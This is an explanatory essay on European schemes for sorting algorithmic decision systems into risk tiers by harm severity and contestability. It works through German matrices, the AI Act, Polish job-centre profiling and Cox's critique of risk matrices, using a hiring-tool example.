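# Sorting algorithmic systems into risk tiers by severity of harm and by how far people can contest the decision

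## What are risk tiers, and what does it mean to contest a decision?

An algorithmic decision-making system is software that makes or contributes to decisions about people. Banks use these systems to assess loan applications, and welfare agencies use them to allocate benefits. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, who is often not the person using the software. A risk tier is a class of systems that carry the same duties, whether required by law or only recommended by an expert body. Several European frameworks assign tiers by severity of harm, which depends on the intensity of the possible damage, the number of people it reaches and its effects on society. Some also consider contestability, which is how far decision subjects can learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed.

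Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, found that automated systems in migration and asylum offices mostly assist officials without replacing them. From 2015 to 2020, for example, the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers examined applicants rated as higher risk more closely. When two civil society organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It was still an algorithmic decision-making system, because the rating affected how officers treated each application.

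A single rule would not suit all this software. If lawmakers required documentation, testing and outside audits for every program that sorts people, a tennis club's booking system would need the same paperwork as a tool that flags families for benefit fraud. Rules light enough for the tennis club would leave those families with almost no protection from serious harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, as Palmiotto recounts, thousands of families went into debt after a discriminatory risk assessment flagged them, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care.

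Tiers are the usual compromise. The EU's AI Act bans some practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems and lighter transparency duties on others, and leaves the rest alone, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). But two systems that differ only slightly can fall into different tiers and face very different obligations, which gives a company a reason to describe its product so that it falls into the lower one.

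### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer advertises one post and receives 300 applications. It has bought software that scores each CV and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads the top 30 applications and invites six people to interview. The 270 applicants ranked below the top 30 get a standard rejection. They never see the ranking and may not know that there was one.

Under the AI Act, the software company that developed the tool and placed it on the market is the provider, and the employer, which uses the tool under its own authority, is the deployer. The applicants are the decision subjects. They typically have no contract with the provider and no standing with the employer beyond having applied. The employer also has little to gain from looking for mistakes. If the six people it interviews are good enough, it loses little by missing a seventh who should have been interviewed.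 *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes a similar point about decision-makers in general, who often have little incentive to hand over evidence that somebody could use against their decisions.

### Oversight, explanation, challenge, avoidance, reversal

People who say that a system is "under human control" or "open to challenge" can mean quite different things. At least five need separating.

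Human oversight is supervision by the organisation that runs the system, for example when a recruiter notices a strong candidate in 41st place and moves her up. The candidate plays no part in this and will probably never hear of it. Some research on "contestability" is about this kind of correction. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes tools that let expert users explore and correct a model from arrangements that let the subject of a decision appeal it, and notes that the person can appeal without any contact with the software.

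How useful an explanation is depends on what the person affected by the decision wants to do with it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use a CV filter much like the one above. A rejected applicant learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. She can act on that before she next applies, which researchers call recourse, but recourse takes the rejection as correct. If she learns instead that she would have got the interview had she been three years younger, she cannot change her age, but the explanation may be exactly what she needs for a complaint.

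Researchers disagree about how well explanations can support a complaint. Huang and Grote think that a counterfactual of this sort (a statement of what would have changed the result) can be enough when it involves a feature the employer should not be using. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard explanation methods, even combined with common sense, show at most that the model makes errors somewhere among cases similar to the person's, which is a weak reason for overturning the decision in that person's case. The two groups disagree partly because Huang and Grote want enough evidence to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues want enough to reverse the result. Huang and Grote are also concerned here with discrimination, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues look for errors of fact and prediction and deliberately do not question the decision-maker's norms.

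A challenge is an objection by the decision subject that somebody with the power to change the decision has to consider. The EU's data protection law lists a right to obtain human intervention alongside a right to contest the decision, and Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that contesting means more than getting a human involved or objecting in general terms. For example, a second recruiter who glances at the file and confirms the score without reading the applicant's letter has intervened without answering her. Contestability has no agreed definition, though. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed public submissions on a discussion paper about AI and found no consensus on whether contestability was an end in itself or a means to one, although the submissions did treat it as a way of protecting individuals. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision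 Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, uses "contestability" to mean the whole system's openness to human intervention from design onwards, and "appeal" to mean opposition to a particular output.

People can avoid a system only if they have alternatives. An applicant who dislikes automated ranking can apply elsewhere, but this protects her only if other employers do things differently. If most of them buy the same software, she will keep getting the same score. In the German risk models, this is part of a person's dependence on the decision, which is greater the less able she is to avoid the system, switch to another or obtain redress.

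Reversibility, finally, is how far the effects of a decision can be undone once it is found to be wrong. An employer can still interview a wrongly rejected applicant while the post is open. After the employer has hired somebody else, even a successful complaint may bring an apology or money, but not the job. Reversibility therefore depends on timing as well as on the kind of harm, and a right to challenge that takes six months to exercise does little for an applicant if the vacancy closes in three weeks.

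### How they came apart in Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The software scored the answers to 24 questions, and the profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. About a third of the unemployed were assigned the third profile, which excluded them from the regular programmes, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

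Formally, there was human oversight, since a counsellor conducted the interview and could change the profile that the software proposed. Counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 ministry figure cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. This low rate could mean that the classifications were good and needed few corrections. But it is hard to believe that counsellors were weighing each result, because they had to justify each change in writing, the software reminded them that it recorded all changes, and most interviews in 2015 lasted four minutes or less.

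Unemployed people got little explanation of their profiles. The ministry refused to disclose the algorithm until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016, and one unemployed person told the researchers that they did not know which profile they had. Then the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published the interview questions and the scoring rules. *Poland*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated systems, credits this with helping people understand the system, and in some cases game it. People still had no dedicated procedure for appealing against their profile, and some complained under general administrative law instead.

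Zielona Linia, the information service of the Polish job centres, told people that if they refused to have a profile drawn up, they would lose their unemployed status for 120 days the first time, 180 days the second and 270 days for any further refusal. Niklas writes in *Profiling the unemployed* that the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category once it was assigned. Even a successful change could only give access to programmes from then on, not to a training course that had already finished.

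In June 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), held that the lack of a separate appeal against the profile was compatible with the constitution. It struck down a different provision, which had let a minister settle by regulation matters that belonged in an act of parliament, including what data the tool could use. The government then abolished the system. Institutions had successfully contested the tool, even though individuals had no separate appeal against their profiles.

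Another Polish system, by contrast, lets people contest an error quickly and before it harms them. Since 2013, software has checked each patient's insurance status before a visit to a doctor or hospital, and out-of-date records have produced thousands of errors. Patients cannot easily avoid the check and need not understand it. But GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes how someone wrongly shown as uninsured can sign a statement disputing the result, see the doctor anyway and send proof within two weeks. This works less well for migrants without a national ID number and homeless people without papers, who have trouble producing the proof.

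### Before use and after the decision

A risk tier applies to a system before the system has made any decisions about people. Under the AI Act, the tier depends largely on the intended purpose, which is the use for which the provider designs and presents the system. The resulting duties bind the provider and the deployer even if no applicant ever complains. A person gains a right to contest after a decision, and to use it they have to know that there was a decision, suspect that it was wrong and make the effort to object.

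The burden of proof shifts accordingly. Huang and Grote write that developers and decision-making authorities have to show that a model is reliable for the whole population on which they use it, whereas a person contesting a decision has to find the error in her own case. A tool can be wrong about her even if it passes every test of overall reliability. Huang and Grote assume full automation for simplicity. If a recruiter makes the final decision, the applicant would also need to know how the recruiter interpreted the score, and a bad score does not prove that the decision was bad.

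This would be true even of a perfect model. Freiesleben and colleagues write *p(x)* for the probability that a person with features *x* has the property the decision-maker cares about, and *τ* for the threshold that this probability must exceed for a favourable decision. Suppose the property is doing the job well, *τ* is 0.5, and *p(x)* is exactly 0.3 for each of 100 applicants. The tool rejects all 100, though about 30 of them would have done the job well. In their terms, those 30 rejections are epistemically correct, because the features warranted them, but normatively incorrect, because they misjudged the person. Better testing before launch can improve the estimates but cannot remove these errors, which come from deciding on incomplete information.

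Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that could help one of the 30, because each should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards. The first is an incorrect entry, as when a CV reader records two years of experience for an applicant who has twelve. The second is a decisive fact that the model left out, such as a year in which she did the same job well as a temp. The third is conflicting predictions about her from other models with equally good support. The applicant is most likely to spot the wrong entry or missing fact, provided she can find out what the employer's file contains, but she has almost no way to discover the conflicting models by herself.

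When a regulator puts a system in a lower tier because people can contest its decisions, the regulator is predicting how well appeals will work before anyone has filed one. If that prediction is too optimistic, applicants have less protection both before and after a decision, because the provider and deployer had lighter duties and the remedy meant to make up for this does not work.

Europe has four groups of rules and proposals on these matters. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018 and includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the German government, proposed five levels of regulation for algorithmic systems. In the same period German academics, including the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, developed matrices that plot possible harm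 against dependence on the decision. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared on 12 July 2024. An amendment in 2026 postponed much of it. The Act's rules for high-risk systems in listed sensitive fields, including recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. So for now the employer with the 300 applications has to comply with the GDPR but not with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

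## How do the German risk models rank systems?

Germany's Data Ethics Commission arranged its five risk levels as a pyramid. Several groups of researchers instead used a matrix, a chart that places each system according to two separate judgements. All of the German models give great weight to harm, but they differ on what else counts, and only some include a person's chance of getting a decision changed.

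### The Data Ethics Commission's pyramid

The Commission wrote about algorithmic systems in general and treated AI as one type. It called a system's potential for harm its "criticality", which it based on how severe the harm could be and how likely it is to occur.

Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how many people could suffer and how badly, and the harm to society as a whole, which may exceed the sum of the individual harms. The Commission included harm that is hard to express in money. Likelihood depends on the software's role in the decision, how complex the decision is, what effects it has, and whether those effects are reversible. Both severity and likelihood can also depend on whether a state body or a company runs the system and, if it is a company, how much market power it has.

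Placing reversibility under likelihood is odd, because an employer's ability to interview a wrongly rejected applicant later doesn't make the rejection any less likely. The placement makes sense if only the harm left after corrections counts, in which case a good appeals procedure would lower a system's criticality.

The Commission distinguished three degrees of software involvement in decisions. In an algorithm-based decision, a person decides with the help of information that software has calculated. In an algorithm-driven decision, the output leaves that person little real freedom to decide otherwise. An algorithm-determined decision takes effect automatically. A single hiring round can contain more than one of these. The recruiter's choice among the top 30 applications is algorithm-based, or algorithm-driven if she mostly follows the ranking. The rejections of the other 270 applicants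 are effectively algorithm-determined, because nobody considers those cases individually.

At Level 1, where the potential for harm is zero or negligible, operators have no duties beyond the ordinary quality requirements for products. From Level 2 (some potential for harm) up, the Commission wanted operators to label their systems and publish a risk assessment, and supervisory authorities to be able to check systems already in use. At Level 3 (regular or significant potential), an authority may have to approve a system before anyone uses it. At Level 4 (serious potential), a system may also need constant supervision through a live interface, and its operator may have to publish the factors in the calculation, their weights, the data and the decision-making model. For Level 5 systems, which have an untenable potential for harm, the Commission recommended a complete or partial ban.

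Hansen (2021), in *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, illustrates Level 1 with a drinks machine and a spam filter, and Level 5 with autonomous weapons. The three levels in between share one example, dynamic pricing, which becomes more critical when the seller personalises the prices and more critical again when the seller has market power. The software may hardly differ between these levels, but the customer's position changes, because she can avoid a high price only if another seller offers the same product.

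Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020) that ascribing a potential for harm even to a drinks machine would not build trust in digital technology, and it predicted overregulation and useless bureaucracy. This criticism is a little unfair to the Data Ethics Commission, since Level 1 involves no special measures. Wendehorst, who had co-chaired that commission, repeated in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that most algorithmic systems need no regulation at all. Still, somebody has to establish that a system belongs at Level 1, which takes work when the case is less obvious than a drinks machine.

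Apart from reversibility, the Commission treated contestability mainly as something for regulators to create where the risk is high. It wanted everyone subject to profiling to have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, even when a human makes the final decision, and to have ways of acting when mistakes occur. Their access to the decision itself would depend on the system's criticality, so an applicant would have stronger rights if the risk was higher. In some of the matrices, a system also counts as less risky because people already have a remedy.

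### What is agency loss?

Krafft and Zweig first proposed their matrix in 2019. *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, by Krafft, Zweig and König, appeared online in October 2020 and gives the fullest theoretical account of it. The paper uses a model from economics and political science in which a principal relies on an agent. The owners of a company, for instance, rely on a manager who may have interests of her own and who knows more than they do about what she is doing. Agency loss is the difference between how the agent behaves and how it would behave if it met the principal's legitimate expectations.

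Krafft and colleagues treat the person subject to the decision as the principal. In hiring, that is the applicant, though one could instead make the employer the principal and ask whether the ranking tool finds good staff. Their choice is natural for a search engine or a dating app, because the person affected has asked for the service. It takes more argument for job applicants, who did not ask to be ranked. The authors call such people "external principals" and say they have legitimate expectations because the decision affects their welfare or rights, whether or not they have a contract. An applicant can expect the tool not to mark her down for her sex or ethnicity, though she cannot expect to get the job. Strictly speaking, the agent is the software together with the people who commission, design and implement it, but the authors often call the software alone the agent.

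Some mistakes involve no agency loss. Krafft and colleagues accept that any decision-maker, human or machine, will get some cases wrong, and they concentrate on avoidable bad decisions. The 30 good applicants whom the tool rejected because their probability of success was 0.3 were unlucky, but they suffered no agency loss if the tool made proper use of appropriate information. The applicant whose file showed two years of experience instead of twelve did suffer agency loss.

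The decision subject will find it hard to notice a problem with the tool. She does not know how accurate it is, what it is meant to achieve or which of her details it uses, and it works too quickly and too far out of sight for her to follow what it is doing. Krafft and colleagues doubt that individuals can usually correct such problems, because people lack the time and expertise and some faults show up only across many cases. Firms also have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a system secret, such as preventing people from gaming it. The researchers therefore want regulators and other institutions to hold systems accountable on the decision subject's behalf.

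### The two axes of the matrix

One axis shows how much harm could follow from agency loss. This depends on what the decision is about and how many people it affects, so a trivial harm can become significant if it reaches millions. Some systems also do collective damage that nobody can trace to particular individuals.

The other axis shows the scope for agency loss, which takes the place of probability in an ordinary risk assessment. Krafft and colleagues chose "scope" because regulators may not know the exact probabilities, and they thought this uncertainty could itself justify stricter rules. In *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen*, Plattform Lernende Systeme likewise considers the risks of AI hard to foresee or estimate because they are so varied.

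Four factors determine the scope:

- **Choice and switching.** Operators have a reason to satisfy people who can easily go elsewhere. Where a few firms dominate, that reason weakens, and people may be unable to opt out of a state system at all.
- **Whether people can judge the output.** Somebody who buys a jacket on a website's recommendation knows whether she likes it. A rejected applicant cannot tell from her rejection letter whether the ranking was fair.
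- **Unpredictability from complexity.** A sufficiently complex system can learn things that its designers neither intended nor foresaw.
- **Full automation.** If the output takes effect without human re-evaluation, a last safeguard is missing.

This list does not include a right of appeal. The closest item is human re-evaluation, but the operator can provide that for its own purposes without letting anyone object.

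### Classes 0 to 4

Krafft and colleagues divide the matrix into five classes and match each with a kind of accountability. Their example for Class 0 is a service that picks clothes to suit a customer's taste and posts them to her. She keeps what she likes and returns the rest at little or no cost. She can tell if the choices are poor and try a competitor, so market accountability is enough and regulators need to do little or nothing.

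The adverts beside a search engine's results belong in Class 1. A provider could use them to favour its own products, and although each advert does negligible harm, the distortion of competition adds up. Users cannot detect this bias because they do not know what unbiased adverts would look like over many searches. Krafft and colleagues call for outcome accountability, in which the operator discloses general information about the system and outsiders test it as a black box by comparing its inputs with its outputs. To test a hiring system, for example, outsiders might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name.

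Class 2 contains the tool that a company uses to select job applicants. Krafft and colleagues also include a social network that filters information for millions of people and so might damage public debate. They describe the possible harm as "unacceptable, although not existentially severe". Black-box tests are not enough for this class, and they ask for objective-based accountability, which means that inspectors can verify the system's objective and how well the system meets it. Inspectors might examine the training data and the statistical model, recalculate the quality measures, and check that the system meets a stated fairness requirement. Software can be inspected this way if its developers prepare for it in advance, whereas a human recruiter's motives cannot.

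The main example for Class 3 is medical diagnosis, such as detecting breast cancer in tomographic images. A missed tumour can kill, and a false alarm may lead to a mastectomy for a healthy woman. Such systems call for process accountability, which Krafft and colleagues compare to the validation of aircraft autopilots. Auditors examine the data, the learning procedure and how the developers assessed quality, and they can trace individual decisions afterwards. This requirement may rule out models that people cannot interpret. Even a thorough audit leaves some questions open, such as whether it is worse, in criminal justice, to detain a person who would not have reoffended or to release one who does. Krafft and colleagues see strong reasons to involve more people than the regulator in that choice.

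In Class 4, nobody should use an algorithmic system. Lethal autonomous weapons are one candidate, and the authors mention political microtargeting, the tailoring of online campaign adverts to individuals, as a case still under debate. They did not intend sharp boundaries between the classes. The appropriate intensity of regulation changes with the harm and the scope for agency loss.

Krafft and colleagues put hiring tools in Class 2, which lets an inspector find out whether a tool generally discriminates against women. Only Class 3 requires individual decisions to be traceable, yet a rejected applicant who wants her rejection overturned needs evidence about her own case. Class 2 is therefore better for exposing bad systems than for helping an individual contest a decision.

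### Dependence on the decision

The 2019 matrix also formed the basis of the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice*, which appeared in 2020. The engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group, and Krafft was a member. The group kept the five classes and put the intensity of potential harm on one axis. Its harm criteria are the effect on fundamental rights, equality and social justice, the number of people affected and the effect on society. It warned against simply multiplying damage by probability, which would equate going out without an umbrella before a storm with a nuclear accident. The second axis it called dependence on the decision, and it named three components:

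- **Control** means that a meaningful human action comes between the output and its consequences. An online shop recommends a product, but the shopper decides whether to buy it. In the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power station, the machine acts without a human intermediary.
- **Switchability** is the ability to change to another system or to avoid the algorithmic decision altogether. It is low where there is a monopoly, including a government one, and where opting out has social repercussions, as in health care.
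- **Redress** is the possibility of challenging or correcting a decision, including the time it takes to deal with the request properly.

Control is often less reassuring than in the shopping example, where the shopper controls a decision about herself. In hiring, the recruiter has the control, and the applicant benefits only if the recruiter happens to use it in the applicant's favour.

Switchability corresponds to choice, one of the four factors behind agency loss, and control corresponds roughly to the absence of full automation. Redress has no counterpart among the four factors. The group's main components of dependence do not include people's ability to judge the output or the system's unpredictability, so an opaque model and a simple points table could rank equally high on the dependence axis. The group dealt with opacity mostly through the duties attached to each class.

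The group expected most systems to fall into Class 0, where they would need no ethics rating. In Class 1, the operator provides an interface for black-box analysis and explains how the system fits into the wider decision process. In Class 2, the operator fully discloses the input data to an audience that the regulator determines, and outsiders can verify the operator's claims about quality. Class 3 permits only decisions that humans can understand, and experts must be able to check all the information within a reasonable time. Class 4 permits no algorithmic decision-making system. To show how much depends on context, the group imagined a single recommendation algorithm that selects clothing adverts, search results, job adverts, election adverts or access to medicines. The components could be the same in all five uses, but the group would not regulate all five in the same way.

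A developer whose system falls into Class 4 may redesign it to reduce the harm or the dependence enough to qualify for Class 3. Since redress is part of dependence, a better complaints procedure can help move a system into a lower class. That is reasonable if the procedure works. But if the regulator doesn't check, the developer can escape some duties by promising a procedure that hardly anyone will be able to use.

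### The labour ministry's checklist

Germany's labour ministry brought public employment and social insurance bodies together in the Network AI in Employment and Social Protection Services to agree on how they should use AI. The members adopted the network's *Guidelines for the Use of AI in the Administrative Work* as a voluntary commitment while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The guidelines turn the matrix into a list of questions that a project manager can work through.

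The manager begins with a plausible worst case, without yet considering how probable it is. A wrong decision about €1,000 is more serious than one about €100, especially if the recipients are poor or need the money to live on. The manager then answers questions about switchability, human oversight and correctability, which correspond to the three components of dependence. The manager assumes the worst case for every answer.

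The Network discusses contestability under correctability, in more detail than the other groups do. The manager has to consider whether people know that AI was involved and that they can object. An appeal may be too complicated or slow to use, and it may lead to a full re-evaluation or only a cursory one. People's situation may also get worse while they wait, for instance if the authority is withholding a benefit they depend on. Under switchability, the manager also has to consider whether a review takes place without the AI system. The Network wants a human to look at the substance of the case, because repeating the same process would achieve nothing.

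For oversight, the manager should find out whether staff have enough information, time and competence to check an output, and what happens to an official who goes against it. The Polish job centres would have done badly on these questions, because interviews lasted four minutes and officials had to justify in writing any decision to go against the output.

One of the Network's examples is software that checks whether benefit applications are complete. If it warns people about a missing document while they are filling in the form, they can fix the problem at once, and dependence is low. Dependence rises slightly if the software has to approve the form before anyone can submit it, and again if the authority uses the software for its own review. It is higher still when staff cannot properly verify the result before they reject an application. It is highest when the software sends automatic rejections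 and reapplying is difficult.

The checklist places a system on the matrix but does not assign it a numbered class. The Network acknowledged that nobody yet had a definitive account of which measures should follow from each position, and it intended to revise the guidelines once the AI Act was in place. A public authority can use the result to decide whether to go ahead and what safeguards to add, but two authorities with the same result might add quite different safeguards.

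### The system and its use

The lawyer Ferdinand Müller, the computer scientist Martin Schüßler and Elsa Kirchner of DFKI, the German AI research centre, wanted a matrix for a different reason. They argued that algorithmic systems vary so much in form and purpose that they are difficult to classify on a single scale. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021) sets out their alternative, which separates system-related risk from application-related risk.

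System-related risk comes from the algorithm, the model or the training data. A system may produce biased results, or results that people cannot understand and correct. A system that keeps learning during use carries more risk than one that stays the same. Application-related risk comes from the field of use and the rights at stake. Each system's position on the matrix falls into a green, yellow or red area.

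The team's first example is a dating app with so many parameters that people can barely interpret its results. Its system-related risk is high, but the team rates it green because people choose to use it and need not fear physical or financial damage. The Data Ethics Commission, which also counted non-material harm, might have rated it as riskier.

COMPAS, software that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is red. The application-related risk is high from the outset because COMPAS affects people's liberty and the state applies it, so they cannot escape it. The system-related risk is also high because COMPAS uses 137 parameters and, as researchers showed in 2016, overestimated the risk of reoffending for people of colour. Another group reduced the distortion and made the calculation easier to understand by using fewer parameters. The Weizenbaum Institute team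 says the same strategy could, in theory, move COMPAS from red to yellow.

The case against a single scale is weaker than it first appears, because the Data Ethics Commission also began with two judgements and three colours are themselves a scale. But the matrix preserves the reason for a system's rank. It shows that a simpler model would make COMPAS less risky but not harmless, because somebody's freedom would still be at stake. A regulator who knew only that COMPAS was at Level 4 would have to look up the reasoning to learn this.

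The team also counts a person's ability to avoid a system as part of application-related risk, alongside the damage they might suffer. This axis therefore covers both the dating app users' freedom to stay away and the defendants' lack of it. The other matrices put avoidance on the second axis, separate from harm. Neither axis in the team's model explicitly includes appeals.

### Where does the applicant-ranking tool belong?

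Only Krafft and colleagues assign a class to tools that select applicants, and they choose Class 2. With the other models, readers have to apply the criteria themselves, and small details can change the result.

Level 3 of the pyramid seems to fit the hiring tool best. The Data Ethics Commission counted discrimination among the serious harms, a job matters a lot to most people, and nobody can reverse the rejection after the employer has hired someone else. Level 4 could be justified if a public body or a dominant employer used the tool. At Level 3, the employer might need approval before using the tool. For Class 2, Krafft and colleagues want inspectors to be able to verify a system's objectives, which is demanding but need not involve a licence.

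The AI Ethics Impact Group's Class 2 covers individual decisions with a significant negative impact, such as hiring. But Class 3 includes any system that operators use without the knowledge of the people affected, and the applicants may well not know about the ranking. Read strictly, the criteria put the tool in Class 3, and the employer could use it only if humans can understand its decisions. Telling the applicants about the ranking might be enough to move the tool to Class 2, even if they could still do nothing about the result.

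An employer could also use the labour ministry's checklist, although it was written for public authorities. For rankings, it recommends judging human oversight twice, once for the cases that the software selects and once for the effect of the selection itself. Oversight is good for the top 30 applications and absent for the rest. If the recruiter made informed random checks among the rest, the tool would fall somewhere between the extremes. As things stand, the applicants with the most reason to complain get the least human attention. They also have no appeals procedure, so their dependence is high.

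On the Weizenbaum matrix, the application-related risk is substantial, and the colour probably depends on the model. A points table based on published criteria might be yellow. A model trained on past hiring decisions could be red because its scores can be biased. The Network AI in Employment and Social Protection Services describes an Amazon application that scored candidates and substantially favoured men. The training data did not state anyone's gender, but other details in the CVs correlated with it.

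Each of these second axes either combines contestability with other factors or leaves it out. The table illustrates this by showing how four changes to the tool would affect its assessed risk, judging by the factors listed in each model.

| Change to the hiring process | Pyramid | Agency-loss matrix | Dependence matrix and checklist | System and application matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second recruiter rereads any application on request while the post is open | Lower: easier to reverse | No factor for appeals | Lower: better redress | No factor for appeals |
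| A simple, published points table replaces an opaque model | Possibly lower | Lower: more predictable | Little direct effect | Lower: less system-related risk |
| The software invites the top six without a recruiter | Higher: larger role for software | Higher: full automation | Higher: less control | No factor for automation |
| Most employers adopt the same tool | Higher: more people affected | Higher: less choice | Higher: less switchability | Higher: harder to escape |

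Even when a model counts redress, the total score can hide it. A Polish patient can hardly avoid the insurance check but can easily dispute it. A customer of the clothes service may have no formal appeal, but she can return the jacket and switch to a competitor. An assessor might give both systems the same moderate score for dependence. The patient would lose her protection if clinics stopped accepting signed statements, and the customer would lose hers if the competing services closed. A regulator could not tell from the score alone which of these changes to watch for.

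## Can harm and contestability be scored reliably?

To place a system on a matrix, an assessor picks a level for harm and a level for contestability, and a rule turns the two levels into a class. The levels are ordered but have no fixed spacing, so level 4 harm is worse than level 3 by an unspecified amount. Whoever writes the rule must still decide how much extra harm a given improvement in contestability can make up for, and the order of the levels isn't enough to determine that.

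### How the labels change the ranking

Suppose an assessor scores harm and dependence on the decision from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two scores. A tool that flags families for benefit fraud gets 5 for harm but only 2 for dependence, because an official hears every family before stopping any payment. A tool that ranks job applicants gets 3 for harm and 4 for dependence. The hiring tool faces the stricter rules because it scores 12 (3 × 4), while the fraud tool scores 10 (5 × 2).

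A second assessor agrees with the first on the facts about both systems but thinks each level of harm is about twice as bad as the one below, so she labels the harm levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The fraud tool then scores 16 × 2 = 32 and the hiring tool 4 × 4 = 16, which reverses their order.

The hiring tool's label for dependence is twice the fraud tool's, so the hiring tool ranks higher whenever the label for the worst harm is less than twice the label for the middle one, as 5 is less than twice 3. Whoever chooses the labels therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how much worse it is for a family to lose its benefits than for an applicant to miss an interview. The ranking is independent of the labels only when one system is at least as high as the other on both axes. For example, if the fraud tool had 5 for harm and 4 for dependence, it would outrank the hiring tool under any numbering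 that rises with each level.

The German researchers mostly avoid this arithmetic by dividing the chart into classes. But drawing a boundary that puts the hiring tool in a higher class than the fraud tool involves the same trade-off the first assessor made.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published the best-known mathematical critique of risk matrices in 2008. He examined how well the ratings in an ordinary matrix, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, reproduce the order of the underlying risks. The natural measure of those risks is expected loss, which is probability multiplied by severity. A 10% chance of losing €1,000, for example, is an expected loss of €100.

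"What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, often less than 10%. Consider a matrix in which probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and each axis is split at 0.5. A hazard in the lower half of both axes is "low", one in the upper half of both is "high", and the rest are "medium". Every high hazard has an expected loss (probability times severity) above 0.25 and every low hazard has one below 0.25, so the matrix always ranks those pairs correctly. A medium hazard can have an expected loss anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so it may be smaller than a low one or larger than a high one. If hazards are spread evenly over the matrix, only one pair in eight consists of a low hazard and a high one.

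Cox also described range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. In the small matrix, expected losses of 0.01 and 0.45 can both be rated medium. A harm scale has the same problem if its top level covers every system that affects more than 10,000 people, because a tool used on 11,000 applicants then gets the same rating as one used on 11 million.

His most surprising result is that a random ranking would be better than the matrix's when hazards become less probable as they become more severe. The blog Eight to Late (2009) goes through the proof. Suppose that in the small matrix every hazard's probability is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 has probability 0.35 and an expected loss of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A hazard with severity 0.7 has probability 0.05 and an expected loss of 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium. Every medium hazard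 along this line has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so the matrix ranks all these pairs backwards, while a random ranking would get half of them right on average.

Range compression also affects a matrix of harm and dependence, because it comes from having few levels. The ranking errors are harder to apply to this matrix, because Cox could compare a matrix with expected loss, whereas there is no agreed quantity that harm and dependence together measure. If dependence meant the share of wrong decisions that nobody corrects, multiplying it by harm would give such a quantity, the average harm remaining per wrong decision. But the German version of dependence also includes whether a person can switch to another system and whether a human acts on the output, which are not shares of wrong decisions.

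It is also unclear whether harm and dependence are negatively correlated, the pattern that made Cox's matrices worse than chance. They might be if lawmakers give people the strongest appeal rights where the stakes are highest, as they do in criminal courts. But state systems often make serious decisions about people who cannot go elsewhere, which tends to make harm and dependence rise together.

### Vetoes and lookup tables

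The AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't state how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare several readings. The obvious one, expected risk, can give an extremely severe harm a low score if it is improbable enough. They think the Act fits better with a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator grades severity and then considers probability only for systems above some severity threshold. A regulator who started with probability would end up with a different set of high-risk systems.

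A similar rule for the German matrices would set the tier by harm and use dependence only to separate systems with equal harm. Another rule would set the tier by whichever level is higher. That would protect people from a system that does only moderate harm but leaves them no way out. It would also put a town hall's compulsory queue-ticket machine in the top tier, since nobody can avoid it or appeal against it. Someone who believes that good remedies can excuse serious harm might prefer to use the lower level. The two example systems swap ranks several times from rule to rule.

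| Rule | Fraud tool (harm 5, dependence 2) | Hiring tool (harm 3, dependence 4) | Stricter tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, harm labelled 1 to 5 | 10 | 12 | Hiring tool |
| Multiply, harm labelled 1 to 16 | 32 | 16 | Fraud tool |
| Harm first, dependence breaks ties | 5 | 3 | Fraud tool |
| Higher of the two levels | 5 | 4 | Fraud tool |
| Lower of the two levels | 2 | 3 | Hiring tool |

People making a lookup table choose the tier for each cell themselves instead of calculating it with a formula. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, made one for the AI Act before the Act's text was final. It has five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood, with one of the Act's tiers in each of the 25 cells. A serious harm is minimal-risk if its likelihood is below 20%, high-risk from 20% to 60%, and unacceptable above that. They put a moderate harm with a likelihood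 of 20% to 40% in the limited-risk tier, but concede in a footnote that someone else might think high-risk more correct.

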